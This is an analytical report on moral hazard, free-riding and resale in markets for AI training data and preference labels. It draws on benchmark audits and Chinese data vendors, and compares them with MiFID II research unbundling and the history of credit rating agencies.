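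The report names neither the lab nor the contractors, so it is weaker evidence than the Scale AI documents. But in both cases, the company that took the order passed the work to people it could barely supervise, and the client saw only the result.

Both orders were for a single client, and there is no sign that anyone sold copies to other labs. They show that moral hazard can ruin an exclusive order, but not whether a shared order would have turned out better or worse. Resale could have brought in more money for checking, but more revenue alone might not have helped in the Chinese order, where contractors already had 50 yuan per item and spent very little of it on the work.

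### Faults that lasted in a shared test set

SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming tasks that many labs have used to measure their models. In each task, the model gets a description of a real software problem and must change the code to fix it. The model passes if the new code passes hidden tests. The tasks come from an older collection, SWE-bench, which OpenAI had found to contain unfair tests and vague descriptions. To fix this, OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 candidate tasks, with three independent reviews per task. In August 2024, OpenAI released the 500 it selected, describing them in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) as a more reliable test.

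In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. It examined 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

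They found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks, or 82 of them:

- In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features that the description hadn't requested. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.
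- The other seven had various other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose tasks its model had trouble with, and faulty tests can cause such trouble. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the set would be faulty. A model that failed every faulty task and solved all the others would then score 83.6%, not far above the best reported score.

The faults were hard to notice while models were weak, because a model that fails an unfair test looks the same as one that can't program well enough. Sharing the tasks publicly also helped hide the faults, because a model that remembers an unstated requirement from training can pass an unfair test. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, so the models must have seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31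 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

The February article recommended that labs switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks. In a later audit, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents conducted one, with a researcher making the final decisions, and found 200 broken tasks. Engineers conducted the other, with five reviewing each task, and found 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set is broken and withdraws the recommendation. Other labs that had followed it would have replaced one faulty set with another.

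The first audit took at least 828 individual reviews, and every lab could read the results for free. This is the free-riding problem with inspection. OpenAI paid for the work anyway and told its competitors what it had found, because it uses these tests in safety decisions and wants other labs' scores to be comparable with its own. Neither reason applies to preference labels that a lab has bought.

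SWE-bench Verified shows that a benchmark can have many users without anyone quickly finding and publishing its faults. Faults in preference labels could last even longer, because a lab can't run a label to see whether it works. The case isn't an example of moral hazard, since no vendor was selling the benchmark and its faults survived a careful review.

### Resale when nobody knows where the data came from

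The clearest report of repeated resale concerns recordings for training robots. Workers wear cameras or grippers while they tidy, carry things or clean, and companies sell the recordings by the hour. A supplier interviewed in *数采商眼里的具身智能* (黄, 2026) saw the price of one common type fall from over 200 yuan an hour to a little over 100 in a year. Some recordings that have passed through several layers of subcontractors now cost only a few yuan an hour, and nobody can say where they came from or how many times they have been sold.

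A seller who has already covered the cost can sell copies of excellent data for almost nothing, so the low price doesn't prove that resale made the recordings worse. But when the origin is unknown, a buyer who finds bad data can't tell whose work to avoid, so the original producer risks little by being careless.

Some buyers may not care about quality. The same supplier told 黄 that robot companies preparing to go public had proposed buying from each other so that both could report sales. In one such deal, worth several million yuan, one side bought hardware and the other bought data, but neither delivered anything. Such buyers have no reason to inspect the data, and other buyers can't treat these orders as evidence of its quality.

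### Trial runs and blacklists

Huxiu reports that Chinese labs have started to calculate what they gain from purchased data and to run ablations, which are trial training runs with and without a vendor's data. Labs do this one vendor at a time, and Z Finance reports that they permanently exclude vendors whose data is poor. An ablation can catch poor data in an order whose first 5% passed a spot check, because the model also trains on the other 95%.

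Labs have a financial reason to find bad data, since it can waste expensive computing. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each practice task. A model makes 64 attempts at a task, each producing about 500,000 tokens (pieces of text), at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per training run, and a lab might use the task in five runs. They argue that it makes little sense to spend only $100 on a task that will use so much computing. Their company sells such tasks, so they benefit if labs agree. The argument is weaker for preference labels, because processing one label takes very little computing, although a large batch of bad labels could spoil a whole training run.

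Testing every vendor separately is also costly. A lab with 20 vendors needs 21 training runs, one with all the data and 20 that each leave out a different vendor. It can save money by using small models, but the results may not hold for large ones.

Resale can make an ablation misleading. Suppose two middlemen sell a lab copies of the same useful dataset. If the lab leaves out either copy, the model can still learn from the other, so the result hardly changes. Both suppliers then look nearly worthless, and the lab might blacklist them both. The lab can avoid this by searching for duplicates first, but it may miss reworded copies.

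A vendor blacklisted by a lab loses all future orders from it, but other labs may never hear of the blacklisting, and the vendor might still be able to sell through a middleman. Several people in the Chinese industry told Z Finance that a data company's real protection is knowing the people who control labs' purchasing budgets. Some suppliers reportedly promised shares or part of their income to people who could influence a purchase. According to a purchasing manager, one large lab reasoned that once it had approved a data budget, buying more data could hardly make the results worse. A vendor gains little from careful work when orders depend on connections or unspent budgets.

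### One batch, two verdicts

Z Finance also reports that one lab often calls a batch good after training on it while another calls the same batch bad. It doesn't identify the batches, but if this is true, some data reaches more than one lab, at least for testing. The labs may disagree because their needs differ: a batch that teaches one model a new skill may add nothing to a model that already has it. Their tests are also rough, since labs often judge data by looking at it or by training a very small model.

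Such disagreements make it harder for labs to learn from each other. Take again a trial run that succeeds 80% of the time with careful data and 50% of the time with careless data. Two labs test the same batch independently, and beforehand it is equally likely to be careful or careless:

| Results at the two labs | Chance if the data is careful | Chance if it is careless | Probability that it is careful, given the results |
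|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 64% | 25% | 72% |
| One succeeds and one fails | 32% | 50% | 39% |
| Both fail | 4% | 25% | 14% |

Two matching results are fairly informative, but a split result lowers the probability that the vendor was careful only from 50% to 39%, and the vendor can easily blame it on the second lab's model.

A vendor with more customers also has more opinions to choose from. According to Z Finance, data companies commonly claim that leading labs have used their data and liked it. If four labs judge the data independently, with the same success rates, careless data has a 94% chance of satisfying at least one, so the vendor can nearly always name a happy customer. A single complaint is also weak evidence against a vendor, because careful data has a 59% chance of disappointing at least one of the four labs.

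Relabelling a random sample would give labs a fairer result to share, because it depends much less on what each lab's model already knew.

### Moving the work in-house

A lab can also have its own staff label data. *大模型加速落地背后，数据标注竞争正在升级* (金, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that half of the company's core researchers label data and that this is its most important work at present. A source told Huxiu that 90% of DeepSeek's researchers do some kind of data work, a broader category than labeling. At some labs, whole teams label data while they wait for computer chips to become available.

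Moral hazard can also arise inside a lab, with no vendor or resale involved. The researchers who train a model know what data it needs and suffer the consequences if they label it carelessly, but the lab can still have trouble rewarding careful work. An industry insider told Z Finance that ByteDance's video team produced excellent data because its leaders did much of the work themselves, but that nobody wanted to lead a similar effort for language models because the internal rewards had broken down. At many large Chinese companies, researchers win promotions for papers and new model designs, while those who clean data find it hard to prove what they contributed.

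Some labs are moving in the opposite direction. Huxiu reports that ByteDance used to rely mainly on data from its own apps and basic labelling by its own staff, but now buys data on a large scale. In August 2026 it put a single company-wide department in charge of finding suppliers, buying data and checking deliveries. If one ByteDance team discovers bad data, this department can stop other teams from buying from the same vendor. Such coordination is much harder to arrange between rival labs.

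Labs can also hire outside experts directly. No contractors then take a share of the payment, but the lab has to verify the experts' qualifications and check their work itself. Alibaba and ByteDance run platforms for professionals that pay 100 to 500 yuan per task, while the students at the end of the subcontracting chain earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The rates aren't directly comparable because the professionals' tasks may be much larger.

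## Comparable markets: research, ratings and datasets sold to many buyers

Stockbrokers' research and credit ratings resemble a dataset sold to several AI labs because they cost a lot to produce and little to copy, and customers can't easily judge how much care went into them. Both industries have changed how they charge, so economists can compare quality before and after. When European investment funds had to start paying for research separately, they got fewer forecasts but more accurate ones. When rating agencies began charging the companies they rated instead of investors, ratings rose, and economists disagree about whether they also became less accurate. Neither change isolated the effect of the number of buyers, so these markets provide only indirect evidence about resale.

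### Research that seemed free

Banks and brokers employ analysts who forecast companies' profits and recommend buying or selling their shares. Investment funds traditionally paid for this research through the commissions brokers charged on their trades, with no separate price for it. A fund could pass the commissions on to its investors, who couldn't tell how much went on research.

From 3 January 2018, MiFID II, a set of EU rules for financial markets, required brokers to charge separately for research. Fund managers had to pay for it out of their own profits or from a budget agreed with their clients. Brokers could still sell one report to many funds, but each fund now saw the price and could refuse to pay it.

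Guo and Mota (2021) measured the effect of MiFID II by comparing listed companies in the EU and the US from 2014 to 2018. The rules didn't apply to research on American companies in the same way, so they probably caused any change that appeared only in Europe. In IR Impact's *How Mifid II has increased competition and improved research quality*, they report that the average number of analysts covering an EU company fell by 7.67%, while forecast errors fell by 18.02%. Large companies lost 10.74% of their analysts, and smaller ones lost almost none.

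Other researchers found the same pattern. *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research* (Lang, Pinto and Sul, 2019) estimated that analyst coverage fell by about 10%, or 15% among companies that had analysts beforehand, and that forecasts became more accurate. *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms* (Fang, Hope and colleagues, 2020) also found fewer analysts and better forecasts but, unlike the other two studies, found that smaller companies lost more coverage.

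Guo and Mota found that the least accurate analysts were the most likely to leave, which alone could have raised average accuracy, but those who stayed also improved. Fang and colleagues followed the same analysts before and after the rules took effect and found that their forecasts got better too. Lang and colleagues found signs of extra effort. Analysts covered fewer companies each, waited longer after a company's last results before issuing a forecast, and forecast more of the separate items in its accounts.

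Columbia Business School's *Unbundling of Analyst Research* (2020) explains that fund managers didn't worry much about the quality of research while they could pass on its cost, and became more selective once they had to bear it. This is fairly strong evidence that sellers of information take more care when customers can refuse to pay for it. A lab that buys preference labels as part of a larger package might get better labels by asking for a separate price and dropping any that aren't worth it.

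However, better forecasts didn't leave investors better informed overall. Lang and colleagues found that share prices reacted more to each forecast, but not enough to make up for there being fewer forecasts. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, which usually means that traders know less about what they are trading. A lab that bought fewer but better labels could face the same problem, because a reward model also needs enough labels.

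Analysts also became more eager to please the companies they covered, perhaps because a company's managers are a useful source of information. They more often recommended buying the stock, and they issued profit forecasts that companies could easily beat. So the pressure that made forecasts more accurate may also have made them more biased.

Funds and companies made up for some of the lost analyst research. Fang and colleagues found that European funds hired more in-house analysts, much as some AI labs now employ their own annotators. In a later version of their paper, Lang, Pinto and Sul (2023) found that companies that had lost coverage held more investor events and made them more informative. *The Effects of MiFID II on Voluntary Disclosure* reports that European companies also published more guidance about their expected profits, which reduced the harm to trading.

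### Who ended up paying for the research

Separate prices didn't stop some clients from benefiting from research that others had paid for. A global fund manager can use one report for clients on several continents. In *MiFID II Research Unbundling*, Evans, Gómez and Zambrana (2024) argue that the rules gave such managers a financial reason to subsidise European research with trading commissions from clients outside the EU, and they found evidence consistent with this. According to Fang and colleagues, American clients had already noticed that Europeans were paying less and worried that they were covering the difference themselves. Some large managers responded by promising to pay for research out of their own funds in every region.

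This is free-riding on payment, and it fits the theory of several labs contracting with the same annotators, where the labs could split the cost in almost any way. A subsidy from some clients to others doesn't by itself reduce quality, since the broker gets paid either way. It can reduce quality if the clients who pay aren't the ones who can judge the research.

The loss of coverage made the rules controversial. Lawmakers in the EU and Britain reviewed them, as Markets Media's *MiFID II unbundling damaged research and liquidity in London's main market* describes, and later partly reversed them. Since August 2024, Britain has again let fund managers combine payments for research and trading. Critics objected mainly to the smaller amount of research and the harm to trading, so the reversal doesn't mean that separate payment failed to improve forecasts. The reversal could also provide a second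 test of whether separate payment made analysts more careful. If it did, their accuracy should fall again where funds return to combined payments.

Profit forecasts are easier to check than preference labels. Companies publish their actual profits, so within months anyone can see how accurate an analyst was, and funds could tell which research to stop buying. A lab that becomes more selective about labels may struggle to tell which vendor to drop.

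### Why rating agencies stopped charging investors

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. John Moody began rating corporate bonds in 1909, and for about 60 years investors paid for ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds. Its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), did the same in July 1974. Investors can now read the ratings for free.

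One popular explanation for rating agencies' switch from charging investors to charging issuers is the spread of cheap photocopying. An agency that sells ratings to investors depends on them not to pass the ratings on, and photocopiers made this hard to enforce. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites an earlier observation that the two changes coincided. If copying was the cause, free-riding destroyed a business that charged the people who used its information.

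*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) mentions the same explanation but suggests another may be equally important. More companies wanted to borrow from investors, and small or new ones found it hard to get a rating unless they paid for it. Issuers also needed ratings because of regulation. Since 1936, US banks had been unable to hold bonds unless at least two agencies rated them as fairly safe, so a company without good ratings couldn't sell its bonds to banks. The US government gave the large agencies a special legal status only in 1975, after both had switched to charging issuers, so that status can't have caused the change.

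Free-riding was probably one reason rating agencies switched to charging issuers instead of investors, but nobody has shown that it was the main one. S&P went on charging investors for four years after Moody's had stopped, although its customers could photocopy ratings just as easily. Egan-Jones, a smaller agency, has charged investors even though digital files are easier to copy than paper. Copying therefore didn't make it impossible to charge investors, though it may have made it less profitable just as issuers became willing to pay.

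Cole and Cooley's model shows what is at stake. If investors pay and can't overcome free-riding, agencies produce too little information. If issuers pay and must publish every rating, the outcome can be efficient. If they can hide bad ratings, they buy too many, and investors learn less from those they see. (Cooley used to sit on a board at S&P, which has an interest in defending the issuer-pays model.)

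Photocopied ratings are more like stolen or leaked labels than resold ones, because investors who copied ratings paid nothing, while every lab in a shared sale pays for its copy. A vendor can therefore sell to many labs without losing revenue the way the rating agencies may have, as long as the labs don't pass the data on.

### How ratings changed when issuers paid

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings four years before S&P did, which lets economists compare the agencies before and after S&P switched. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) examined the ratings both agencies gave to the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, the change can't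 be explained by companies becoming safer.

Ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise lowered the interest rate on a typical bond by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. Jiang and colleagues conclude that S&P was favouring its new customers.

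But a higher rating can also be a more accurate one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that issuers share private information with the agencies they hire, which should raise the rating if the news is good. The study found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors, and predicted them earlier. Companies that the issuer-paid agencies rated more optimistically also went on to earn higher profits.

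The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because an agency could learn more about its customers and still rate them slightly too high. The evidence on defaults matters most for quality because it tests whether the ratings were right, while the evidence on fees shows that the agency had a motive to inflate them. Given both studies, it is hard to say that quality fell when users stopped paying for the ratings.

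Charging investors doesn't guarantee neutral ratings either. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. Some investors want these bonds but face rules that make poorly rated bonds costly to hold, so they benefit from generous ratings too.

This history bears on whether it matters who pays, but the buyers of preference labels have different incentives. An issuer wants a high rating whether or not it deserves one, while a lab that buys labels for training wants them to be accurate. A milder version of the problem could still arise if one lab commissions a dataset and others buy copies. The annotators would follow the first lab's guidelines, so even careful work would reflect that lab's idea of a good answer.

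### More competition and less reliable ratings

Becker and Milbourn studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P. In the typical industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could test whether Moody's and S&P's ratings changed more where Fitch had gained more market share.

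Where Fitch's share was larger, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one estimate, low-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely as high-rated ones to default within three years when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large, so a low rating became a much weaker sign of default risk.

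Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition reduced the agencies' future profits, so they had less to lose from a damaged reputation, as Klein and Leffler's theory would predict. The ratings themselves seem to have got worse. Becker and Milbourn checked whether defaults were harder to predict in the industries where Fitch had grown, but figures from companies' accounts predicted them just as well there.

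It is harder to show that Fitch caused the decline, because it didn't enter industries at random. Becker and Milbourn tried to get around this by using Fitch's 1995 market share in each industry to predict its later growth, which tended to be fastest where that share was small. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the relationship in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, and the causal claim remains open to dispute.

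Competition seems to have the opposite effect on stock analysts. Fang and colleagues cite research in which analysts' work got worse after broker mergers and closures reduced competition. Becker and Milbourn point out two differences that could explain this. Analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their work, and they make short-term predictions. An agency may rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it matures, so a careless rating can go undetected for many years.

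Feedback vendors fall in between. Labs use the labels they pay for, as investors use analysts' research, and they can train a model on new labels within weeks. But training results are much harder to interpret than a company's profits. Competition between vendors lowers their profits whether or not labs can test the data well, but only labs that can test it well have a reliable way to choose a better vendor. Competition could therefore help those labs and hurt the others.

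Fast growth doesn't necessarily protect quality. Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007, although most of the industry's new profit came from complex securities that Becker and Milbourn didn't study. They note that a temporary boom can make cheating more tempting, because a seller can earn a lot from poor work now compared with what it expects to earn later. A vendor that expects demand for human feedback to collapse in a few years would face the same temptation.

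### Data buyers who judge the seller

*Neither Consent nor Property* draws on fieldwork in a market closer to AI training data than the markets for company ratings and research. One of its two researchers spent four months in 2023 at a research institute attached to the Shanghai Data Exchange, a marketplace for datasets, and also advised two AI start-ups that were trying to buy data. The project also included interviews with more than 30 buyers, sellers and intermediaries between 2022 and 2025.

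One of the start-ups wanted medical images from hospitals. Such buyers couldn't tell beforehand how useful a hospital's images would be, and often neither could the hospital. They relied on the hospital's official rank instead, or in the paper's phrase, they would "price the dataset by pricing the seller". They believed top hospitals had better equipment, kept fuller records and treated more patients with rare diseases. Some spent a long time trying to persuade a single department head at a top hospital, and if that failed, they tried another top hospital rather than settle for several lower-ranked ones.

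Buyers also asked for samples, but the samples rarely changed how much buyers relied on rank. A sample can show whether the images are sharp, but it is too small to show how many rare cases the full dataset contains. Many buyers began with a small purchase and ordered more if it proved useful.

The fieldwork supports the idea that buyers use reputation when they can't judge quality, but this kind of reputation may do little to encourage care. A hospital's rank doesn't depend on the datasets it sells, so the hospital would probably keep its rank after selling a bad one. When a vendor advertises its famous clients or its annotators' degrees, those credentials have the same weakness. They may help a lab find a capable vendor, but they discourage carelessness only if the vendor would lose them by delivering bad labels.

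Hospitals also differ from feedback vendors, which produce labels for sale and are eager to sell them. Hospitals collect images to treat patients, so the data already exists when a buyer arrives. A serious breach of China's privacy law can cost an organisation up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its annual turnover, and the researchers saw few deals completed. The paper's evidence about reputation comes from what people said and did in these negotiations. Its price estimates come from language models standing in for buyers and sellers, so they are weaker evidence about real customers.

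### A few large labs instead of many investors

Free-riding is probably a bigger problem among investors than among AI labs, because each investor gets a smaller share of the benefit from checking. Suppose an inspection costs $100,000 and would make a dataset worth $1 million more to its buyers in total. If five buyers shared that benefit equally, each would gain $200,000 and could profitably pay for the inspection alone, but if 50 buyers shared it, each would gain only $20,000, which is less than the inspection costs. Five labs might still wait for one another to pay, but they would need far less cooperation than 50 investors would.

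Regulation also affects the financial markets in ways that don't apply to labels. MiFID II made every fund in Europe change how it paid for research at the same time, whereas labs would have to negotiate separate prices with each vendor. Many investors need ratings to satisfy regulators, so they may keep using an agency they no longer trust. Cole and Cooley argue that regulators' reliance on ratings distorted them more than the decision to charge issuers did. No law makes a lab buy preference labels, so a vendor that loses a lab's trust can also lose its orders.

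Credit ratings and profit forecasts are on record, as are the defaults and profits they are meant to predict, so economists have been able to measure changes in quality without help from the rating agencies or brokers. Labs keep most of their preference labels and training results private, so the quality of shared labels could fall a long way without anyone outside the industry being able to measure it.
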